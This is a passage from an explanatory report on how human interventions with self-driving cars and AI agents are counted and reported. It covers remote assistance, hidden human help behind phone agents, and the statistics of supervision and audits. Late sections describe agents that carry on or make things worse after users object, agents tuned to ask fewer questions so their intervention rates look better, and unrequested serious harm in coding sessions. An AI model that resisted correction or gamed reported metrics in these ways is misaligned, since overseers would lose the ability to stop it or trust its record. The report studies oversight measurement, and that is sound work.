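This is a clear improvement in some respects. A cautious driver no longer makes a company look worse by taking over early when nothing has failed. Companies must report failures whatever their simulations predict, so they can no longer use simulations to justify leaving events out. In its February announcement, the DMV also extended the reporting of failures, immobilisations and miles to deployed cars, so the reports should now cover commercial service.

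The main loss is data on takeovers after a car in good working order makes a bad decision. If every sensor works but the car starts to turn across a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel, the old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required it. Under the new rule, the company reports it only if it considers the mistake a system failure. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", which might cover a dangerous turn, but a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The hard-braking reports wouldn't include the event either, since the driver acted and not the system. Companies still have to use judgement, but they now decide whether the system failed instead of whether safety required the takeover.

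Readers also lose a data series that went back to 2014 and the record of who ended the autonomous mode. Nobody can convert the old counts into the new ones. Companies still don't divide their miles by type of road, so readers can't calculate a failure rate for freeways.

The new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. This was 26 August 2026 if counted from the day of adoption, the date in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), with the first monthly reports due in mid-September. The last disengagement reports cover the period up to the end of November 2025, so companies seem not to have had to file either kind of regular report for the almost nine months in between. The new system may not last in its present form. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a labour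 union, have promised to challenge the regulations in court and that state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

### What carries over to AI agents

Lin and colleagues expect the same confusion between monitoring and comparison wherever companies collect data from deployed systems, including autonomous agents. California's experience suggests that a warning won't prevent it, because people used the DMV's reports to rank companies every year even though the DMV said they weren't for that. If a report gives intervention and task counts for several agents, readers will probably divide one by the other and rank the agents.

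The easiest mistake to avoid is leaving out the mileage for each type of road. A report that lists an agent's interventions by type of task should list all the agent's tasks by the same types. It also needs to show which tasks people kept from the agent. An accountant who reconciles the difficult accounts by hand and gives the agent the rest will improve the agent's record, just as a test driver improves a car's record by taking the wheel before a hard junction.

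California also shows the drawback of replacing one count with another. Counts of precautionary takeovers and system failures measure different things, and a report on an agent can include both, along with the cause of each intervention. When a definition has to change, the publisher should report results under both the old and new versions for at least one period, as with a change of AI judge.

Other parts of the Californian system have no counterpart in office work, and the most important of these is the mile. A mile in San Francisco is harder to drive than one on an empty freeway, but it is the same distance for every company and any odometer can measure it. Agents have no such unit. Tasks range from a two-line email to a week-long audit, the number of steps depends on the software that logs them, and counting interventions per hour favours slow agents. If a ranking based on miles misled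 people, one based on tasks of unknown size will mislead them more, unless every agent gets the same tasks.

The person in the test car was also a trained employee or contractor whose job was to watch the road. Most people who use agents have other work to do and may notice an error days later or never. A low rate of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a test car. Cars also lose this observer when they operate without a driver. Help then comes as remote assistance, which is guidance from a person elsewhere, and the immobilisation reports don't count the times when this guidance keeps a car moving.

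The DMV's power to suspend a company's permit for failing to file doesn't carry over to AI agents either. A business needs no permit to sell an agent that processes invoices, so a developer can stop publishing an embarrassing intervention rate.

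## Human help that companies do not report

Self-driving cars that run without a test driver still get help from people in offices, sometimes on another continent, and outsiders can't see how often those people step in. Some software agents also depend on workers their users never see. Companies have released very few figures about this help.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven self-driving companies 14 questions about remote assistance, on subjects from drug testing to network delays. In one, he asked how often assistance sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. This question was well designed because it took account of the amount of driving and separated mere requests for help from help that changed the plan.

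None of the seven companies answered it, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which came out at the end of March. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies", in a reply from its senior vice president, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The other companies' letters were no more specific:

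| Company | What it wrote about frequency | Reason for withholding details |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies | Proprietary information; offered a private briefing |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing as the technology improves | Confidential; figures aren't comparable and could mislead |
| Motional | Gave only a change in the type of request | None |
| Nuro | The system handles the vast majority of situations alone | Security, privacy and confidentiality |
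| Tesla | Skipped the question | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets; the raw number is "not material" |
| Zoox | Assistants help only when the car requests it | None |

Motional came closest to providing data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 the share was about 6%. These percentages don't show whether the cars need less help overall. If there were 1,000 interactions in 2022, including 900 about obstacles, the 2026 total would be about 106 if the other 100 stayed constant, but 15,000 if the obstacle cases stayed at 900. A fall is more likely, since Motional credits the change to better lane changes and avoidance, but confirming it would require the totals.

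### How Waymo's cars request guidance

Waymo says that its assistants never drive. According to the company's letter, the car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if its software could confidently proceed. Another program assigns the request to a free assistant with the right certification. The tasks range in complexity from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

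The car keeps driving in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers. If advice arrives, the car's software checks it against current conditions and can reject it. The assistant then returns to a general pool. The exchange usually takes seconds.

Remote assistance can go further at other companies. Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. A single count of "sessions" would not distinguish this from a brief look at a dirty seat.

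A car that can reject a remote assistant's advice can still follow wrong advice. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A simple count of answered requests would include this case without showing that the answer was wrong. A useful report would list wrong advice separately and record whether the car followed it.

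### What 70 assistants can reveal

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or about one assistant per 43 cars. This ratio supports Waymo's statement that nobody continuously watches each car. But it doesn't show the intervention rate, because the assistants could be answering requests constantly or spending most of their shifts waiting.

Seventy assistants working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of labour a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips and drive about 4 million miles in that time, so there are at most 106 seconds of assistance per trip. Two sets of assumptions show how little this narrows down the rate:

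| Assumption | Answers per week | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants are always busy; each answer takes 30 seconds | 1.4 million | 2.8 |
| Assistants are busy 10% of the time; each answer takes 60 seconds | 71,000 | 57 |

The two rates differ by a factor of 20, but both are consistent with the published staffing figures. Neither includes requests that a car resolves before anyone answers. If those made up 90% of all requests, there would be ten times as many requests as answers.

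Waymo has the missing numbers, because it logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many assistants it needs. It argues that the raw number of requests is a weak indicator of how well its cars drive, which is reasonable when most requests need no answer. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and that figure would have addressed much of that objection.

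### Human callers and shoppers

Software companies have used hidden helpers too. Meta's Muse is a personal agent that sends emails, shops and books travel. On 16 September 2026, Meta expanded a public test in which Muse phones US businesses for its users. Around the same time, Meta switched on a "human concierge" for half of its own employees, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. The concierge let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call.

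A Meta vice-president wrote internally that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, but said only that the AI's rate was lower. Some of the AI's failures had little to do with its ability. For example, one employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it heard that the caller was an AI. Koebler (2026) points out in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that the share of calls handled by people is also unknown. One tester learned only after a call that a person had made it.

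The vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosure "was a miss" and told staff that Meta had temporarily withdrawn the calling feature. A spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been overwhelmingly positive and that Meta would release it only with proper disclosures. On 12 November, Meta opened calling to paying subscribers in the US, according to *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026). The announcement did not make clear whether people still help with the calls, according to *El asistente de IA de Meta ya hace llamadas a negocios* (Infobae, 2026).

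Google has been more open about Duplex, its system for booking restaurants and appointments by phone. When it presented Duplex in 2018, Google said the system completed most tasks alone and signalled a human operator when it recognised one it couldn't complete. The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) cites Google as saying that about 25% of calls began with a person and that a person stepped in on about 15% of the rest.

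Out of 100 calls, then, people started 25 and joined another 11, which left 64 fully automated. Google could have advertised 85% automation by counting only the calls that its software started. The newspaper concluded that people still largely operated Duplex. That fits the newspaper's own test, in which people made three of the four successful bookings, but not Google's figures. Four bookings are too few to show which is right, especially as two of the three made by people were at the same restaurant.

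Most of the 25% may not have been failures. Google said it used people when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected that the user was a spammer. According to Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019), the checks also covered foreign phone numbers and restaurants inside hotels. The 15% is a better guide to what the software couldn't handle.

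Google's later post, *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, reports that 99% of calls were fully automated. That would be a large improvement on 64% if the mix of calls stayed the same. If Duplex had also begun making simpler calls, they would account for part of the rise.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a shopping agent in the US in November 2024. When a reporter asked it to buy toothpaste, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. A Perplexity spokesperson told the reporter that there was "human oversight providing occasional support" to complete purchases on time and avoid buying the wrong product, according to TechCrunch's *The race is on to make AI agents do your online shopping* (2024). According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*,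 Perplexity did not disclose how often people stepped in or whether they watched purchases as they happened.

### Successes the agent did not achieve

Suppose users give a phone agent 100 calls to make. It completes 70 alone and passes the other 30 to contractors, who complete 27. Users see 97 successes and may believe the agent achieved them all. If the company counts only users' interventions, it can report 97% success with no human help, although the agent's TCR@0 is 70%.

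Unreported help can also hide a decline in the agent's performance. If the next version completes only 60 of 100 calls alone and contractors complete 37 of the other 40, users still see 97 successes. The only visible sign that the agent has become worse might be the company's wage bill. Customers who rely on the service would find out if the company later cut the number of contractors.

A standard report therefore needs to record who helped:

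| Who helps | Example | What the user sees | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, returns control when it gets stuck | The request for help | Interventions per task, from the product's log |
| The company's staff | Tesla employees assist its robotaxis | Often nothing | Requests, answers and takeovers per task or mile, with the time spent |
| Contractors | Callers for Muse; Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who work through vendors | Often nothing | The same events, from the contractor's records |

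An agent's reliability doesn't depend on who employs the people who help it, so the report should count interventions by staff and contractors together. Otherwise a company could halve its reported intervention rate by outsourcing half the work. The report should still show the contractors' share separately, because customers may care whether people at another firm can read their requests. Help from users belongs in its own column because it takes up the customer's time and the customer already knows about it.

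Reports also need to include tasks that people handle from the start, which made up a quarter of Duplex calls. They need to record the reason for each handover as well. A person may have to make the call because a business refuses to talk to machines or because the agent misunderstands a question, but a better model could fix only the misunderstanding.

### Secrecy and the risk of misreading

The public has several reasons to want these numbers. People share the road with robotaxis whether or not they choose to ride in one, and a company that advertises autonomy should be able to show how autonomous its product is. Muse users might decide not to discuss a medical appointment if they knew a contractor could be making the call. They can't tell from a disclosure that people "may" help whether this happens on one call in a hundred or one in two.

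Waymo argues that disclosing its request rate would give competitors insight into its engineering progress, growth plans and customer service. This is plausible for figures broken down by city and hour. One national figure a year would reveal far less, and Waymo has already published its fleet size, weekly mileage and number of assistants. Companies' disengagement counts in California had long been public, and Google released its Duplex figures voluntarily. Nuro's security concern applies less clearly to a rate, because knowing how often cars request help doesn't tell an attacker how to get into the system.

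Fear of embarrassment probably explains some of companies' reluctance to report human help. One Meta employee warned colleagues that the press would conclude "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans".

May Mobility's objection is more serious. Companies define sessions differently, so readers who compared their rates could easily draw the wrong conclusion, as they did with California's disengagements. Markey's report shows how this might happen, because it treats frequent assistance as evidence that cars rely heavily on people, although a Waymo car may send a request and then resolve the problem itself. Ranking companies by number of requests could even make the cars less safe, because it would reward a company for programming them to ask less often when unsure.

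However, this is more a reason to agree on common definitions than to report nothing. If companies reported requests, answers and changed plans separately, a car that sent a precautionary request and then carried on as planned would not count as a changed plan. Companies could still suppress useful requests, so the report would also need to include crashes and wrong advice alongside the rates. On balance, yearly figures in this form would serve the public at little commercial cost, while detailed logs could go to a regulator in confidence. An outside auditor could check the figures. Waymo has already let the auditor TÜV SÜD visit a remote assistance site and examine its training and daily operations.

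As of March 2026, Markey's office had found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' practices and was working on a bill to regulate them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. California's 2026 rules don't require companies to count remote guidance. The federal and state efforts concern vehicles, so neither would require Meta to disclose how many of Muse's calls a person makes.

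## Why two agents' intervention rates are hard to compare

Anthropic reported 3.3 interventions per session, Google had people work on about 88% of code changes, and Zoox recorded 16 disengagements per million miles. All three figures describe how often people helped a machine, but nobody can use them to rank the products, because the companies counted different events over different amounts of work:

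| Case | Event counted | Per | Who counted | Period | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's staff | Human interventions, with no definition in the main text | Session | Anthropic | August to December 2025 | No |
| Claude Code, all users | Interruptions | Turn | Anthropic; Claude sorted the reasons | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No |
| Claude on the public API | Apparent human involvement | Tool call | Claude | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No |
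| Google DeepMind's code | Changes not fully delegated to an agent | Pull request | Google | September 2026 | No |
| Princeton's tests | Successes, confidence and broken rules; no interventions | Attempt at a task | Software and GPT-4o | Laboratory runs | Largely, since others can rerun the benchmarks |
| The interviewing agent Zara | Faults and critical failures; no interventions | Recorded interview | Human reviewers, whose scores Zhang and Esposito analysed | March to August 2026 | The paper gives statistics, not recordings |
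| Test cars in California | Disengagements | Mile | Each company | Yearly until November 2025 | Anyone can read the filings, but not see what a company left out |
| Remote assistance for driverless cars | Unpublished | Unpublished | Each company | Unpublished | No |
| Google Duplex | Calls that a person started or joined | Call | Google | 2019 | No |

The published figures use eight different units. If companies published records of each run, as in a rollout card, readers could count every company's events the same way, though companies would first have to remove private information. Even if two companies agreed on every definition, their published rates could still rank the worse agent above the better one.

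### Task mix

Take two agents that each handle 1,000 tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Interventions | Hard tasks | Interventions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 4.8% |
| Agent B | 300 | 3 (1%) | 700 | 140 (20%) | 14.3% |

Agent B needs less help than Agent A with both easy and hard tasks, but its overall intervention rate is three times as high because most of its tasks are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

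The remedy is to weight both agents' results by the same mix of tasks. If easy and hard tasks count equally, A's rate is 16% and B's is 10.5%. For a buyer whose work is 90% easy tasks, the rates are 4.8% for A and 2.9% for B. Agent B has the lower rate whatever the weights, because it needs less intervention on both kinds of task. If A needed less on the easy tasks, the order would depend on the weights, and a developer could pick the weights that favoured its product. Reports should therefore give the rate and the number of tasks for each type, so that buyers can apply their own mix.

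Reporting a separate rate for each type of task makes the figures less precise. B's 1% on easy tasks comes from only three interventions, so its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, a range that includes A's 2%. With twenty types of task instead of two, many of the rates would be too imprecise to be useful. Somebody also has to decide which tasks are hard, and a developer that labels its own tasks has a reason to call many of them hard.

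Differences in task difficulty are large enough to affect comparisons. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three attempts at each. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The agents worked without human help, so the study did not measure intervention rates, but an agent that fails more often will usually need more help.

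The decline varied widely by type of work. On a measure that gives partial credit, the agents' average score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This is partly because the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. A report that sorted tasks only by how long they take people would still group easy tasks with hard ones.

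The ranking of models can also change with task length. Qwen3 30B and Mistral 24B succeeded about equally often on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 73.7%. On tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, Qwen's rate was 22.2% and Mistral's was 62.6%. A company that gave both models only short tasks would not see this difference. With newer models, the drop probably occurs on longer tasks, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

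Khanal and colleagues also distorted their task mix by accident. In a trial run, three models with free access hit a daily limit after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%.

### Why a common test is only a partial answer

Benchmarks remove the problem of task mix by giving every agent the same tasks, but those tasks may have little to do with a buyer's work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government catalogue of occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are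 70% and 0.3%.

Benchmarks also test few of the skills that most jobs require. Wang and colleagues weighted each job by how much a skill matters in it, and found that two skills that benchmarks test heavily, getting information and working with computers, together make up less than 6% of employment. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people. An agent that rarely needed help on such tests might need it constantly in a job that is mostly negotiating with suppliers.

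Wang and colleagues suggest a common scale that could help compare agents on real work. Software groups an agent's clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as "edit the layout", and the number of steps gives the task's complexity. An agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it reaches a chosen success rate. This would be fairer than counting raw actions, since an agent wouldn't score higher for needing six clicks to change a font. But the scale is approximate. When an AI judge compared pairs of tasks from neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases. The steps also come from agents' own runs, so an agent that takes a detour could make the same task look more complex.

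A fixed test may be good enough for comparing agents of a single kind. The *Inquesto Score* (2026) rates voice agents on one set of synthetic callers, with explicit definitions of success and failure. Its designers warn that scores are comparable only within the same version of the protocol and don't estimate success with real customers. They plan to add human callers and a second field of work, which would make the test more realistic, but the new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones.

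### Supervision

People can correct only the errors they notice. If an agent errs on 10% of its tasks and its supervisors catch 30% of the errors, they intervene on 3% of tasks. If another agent errs on 5% and its supervisors catch 90%, they intervene on 4.5%. The first agent has the lower intervention rate, but it leaves uncaught errors in 7% of its tasks, compared with 0.5% for the second.

Catch rates as low as 30% are realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking supervisors whether they are checking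 carefully enough would therefore reveal little.

The catch rate depended heavily on the participant and the task. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. If these rates held elsewhere, an agent that erred on 10% of tasks would have an intervention rate of 1.7% in a team of beginners and 5.7% in a team of advanced programmers. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Depending on the task, participants fixed from 8% to 75% of the defects. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants.

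The way an agent's work is displayed may also change what people notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) showed 12 employees of a large technology company the finished work of a web-browsing agent. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A later interface helped another group find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

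Approval requests had the lowest catch rate. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, if people catch less as a session goes on, an agent would seem to need less correction the longer they worked with it.

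People may also become less watchful when an agent does well. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Eleven tasks are too few to establish the pattern, but if it holds more widely, a more reliable agent could have a lower intervention rate partly because its supervisors catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

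Supervisors also intervene when the agent has made no error. If the people watching the agent with a 5% error rate also reject 5% of its correct results, the intervention rate rises by 4.75 percentage points, from 4.5% to 9.25%, and just over half of the interventions follow correct results. People can also disagree about what counts as an error. One of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants asked for every tuna appetiser on a website, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and accepted a result that a stricter user would have rejected.

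The product's settings affect the intervention rate as much as its users do. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so an agent that presents more plans would have more recorded rejections. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software rather than the user checks actions, the default for new sessions on several paid subscription plans. User approvals would therefore fall steeply between July and September even if the model hadn't changed.

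### Auditing the tasks nobody touched

The best remedy is to check a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. In 1,000 tasks, the agent with the 10% error rate makes 100 errors, of which its supervisors catch 30. That leaves 70 errors among the 970 tasks without an intervention. An auditor who checks 200 of these would expect to find about 14 errors, which scales up to an estimate of about 70 across all 970. Adding the 30 caught errors gives the true error rate of about 10%. The calculation also shows that supervisors catch about 30% of errors, which a report could publish too.

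Audits of more reliable agents need larger samples. The agent with the 5% error rate leaves only five errors among the 955 tasks without human intervention. A sample of 200 of those tasks would contain one error on average, and would have about a 31% chance of containing none.

Auditors also have to be better at finding errors than the supervisors they check. An auditor who missed 40% of the errors in the first example would estimate the agent's error rate at 7.2% instead of 10%. Better checking takes time. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 200 audits would take 36 hours, and a legal or financial task could take much longer to check than a short Python function.

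Micro1's reviews of Zara show how much checking is feasible for a company. Reviewers scored an average of about 120 interviews a week, less than 0.4% of the weekly total even by the lowest estimate. This was enough to track a critical failure rate of several per cent. Because reviewers can differ in severity, some of the reviewing effort must also go to having two people check the same agent.

An AI auditor would be cheaper but would miss many errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes with known bugs. The best one found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change and 64.2% of the bugs they had found only afterwards. The test can't measure how many bugs both people and AI missed. A company could use an AI auditor for most of the sample and have experts recheck part of its work to estimate how many errors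 it misses.

Even identifying the tasks without human intervention takes care. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular code repositories. About 13,000 had a recorded review, and 58.77% of those were reviewed only by other agents. But people may have read some of the remaining changes without leaving a comment. An audit of tasks with no recorded intervention would still measure the errors that got through, but not how much unrecorded checking people had done.

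Planting errors is another way to measure how well people supervise. Anthropic's testers saw the text of a dangerous command, but approving it ran nothing harmful. A company could do the same during ordinary work, without expert auditors, and publish the share of planted commands that staff refused. However, staff who knew about the practice might watch for planted commands, and obvious dangers are easier to notice than a subtly wrong invoice total. Planted errors therefore can't replace an audit of real tasks.

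### Rare failures

An agent can do thousands of tasks without a serious failure and still be too dangerous for some jobs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

Upper bound on failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer with 1,000 tasks and no serious failures can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.3%, or one in 333. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks with no serious failures. If one serious failure occurs, the same claim requires about 47,000 tasks in total.

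Comparing two agents takes far more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks from one that fails twice in 10,000, an evaluator would need to run roughly 235,000 tasks on each. Most published comparisons of rare failures will therefore not show which agent fails less often. If one agent has no failures in 1,000 tasks and another has one, the difference is not a good reason to prefer the first.

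The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers notice only 39% of failures, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of hidden defects, 30,000 tasks with no noticed failures support a bound of only about one in 3,900. Serious failures may be especially easy to miss. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 73 people who use agents, and they considered the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice. This was their opinion and not a measured catch rate, but it is a reason not to assume that reviewers would notice a serious failure.

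Treating the tasks as independent is another strong assumption. An agent that processes 30,000 nearly identical domestic invoices hasn't faced 30,000 separate tests, because a fault that affects only foreign invoices would never appear. The tasks also have to come from the same version of the agent. A business with 500 tasks a week would need more than a year to collect 30,000, and its supplier would probably have changed the model by then.

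Developers can shorten the wait by pooling records from many customers, but those customers may use different tools and permissions. They can also deliberately test the agent in dangerous situations, where it fails more often. Such tests can reveal a weakness before it causes harm, but they can't show how often those situations occur in ordinary work. Careful checking is slow either way. At 10.8 minutes each, 30,000 tasks would take one person 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable test coverage of multi-step agents is too expensive for most organisations that use them.

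An easier remedy is to publish the upper bound on the failure rate with the count. A report of "no serious failures in 5,000 tasks" would also state that the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, so that readers don't mistake the result for a perfect record. Marketing departments may object to the addition.

### Incentives

Once buyers compare agents by intervention rate, developers have a reason to lower it, and the quickest way may be to make the agent ask fewer questions. Suppose an agent is unsure about 10 of every 100 tasks, and a person needs two minutes to answer a question and an hour to repair an error. If the agent asks about all ten, it gets them right and the person spends 20 minutes answering. If it guesses and gets four of the ten wrong, the person spends four hours on repairs, but the developer's published intervention rate falls from 10% to zero.

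Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same, but ranking agents by intervention rate could lead developers to train them to ask fewer questions. Even if a report counted answers to an agent's questions separately from corrections, buyers would still need to know how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

People who supervise agents face a similar incentive. If a manager's bonus depends on a low intervention rate, staff may hesitate to stop an agent when they are only fairly sure that it is wrong. The manager could also lower the rate by giving staff less time to check. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to being less attentive when rushing, even if the quality suffered. California's experience with test cars makes the concern plausible, but there is little direct evidence of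 how much such incentives change behaviour, because developers have published intervention rates only occasionally.

For these reasons, reports should show an intervention rate beside the rates of uncaught errors and serious harm. In the unsure agent example, a reader would see interventions fall from 10% to zero while errors rose by four percentage points. If interventions and errors both fell, the agent would probably have improved. If interventions rose and uncaught errors fell, supervision might have improved while the agent stayed the same.

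Anthropic's data on auto mode show that a harm rate could be useful but can easily mislead. Staff had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. In these sessions, fewer human approvals therefore went with a lower rate of serious harm, which a count of approvals alone couldn't have shown.

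But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072% of sessions against 0.063% in manual mode. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Anthropic could settle the first point by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode. Ruling out a difference in tasks would require assigning the mode at random, which some users would object to.

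A report should also record whether each intervention worked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed incidents in which people tried and failed to regain control of an AI agent. In 25 of the 42 such incidents with less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. If a user has to object three times before an agent stops deleting files, a simple count would record three interventions for one error. If the user gives up after the first objection, the count would be only one, even though the agent does more damage.

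Error and harm rates also have drawbacks. They depend on audits, and companies may fear that publishing them will help customers sue. Developers can also define errors narrowly, just as they can with interventions. An outside auditor who chooses the sample and applies the same definitions to every agent would make narrow definitions harder to use, but would need private records that most companies have so far not shared.
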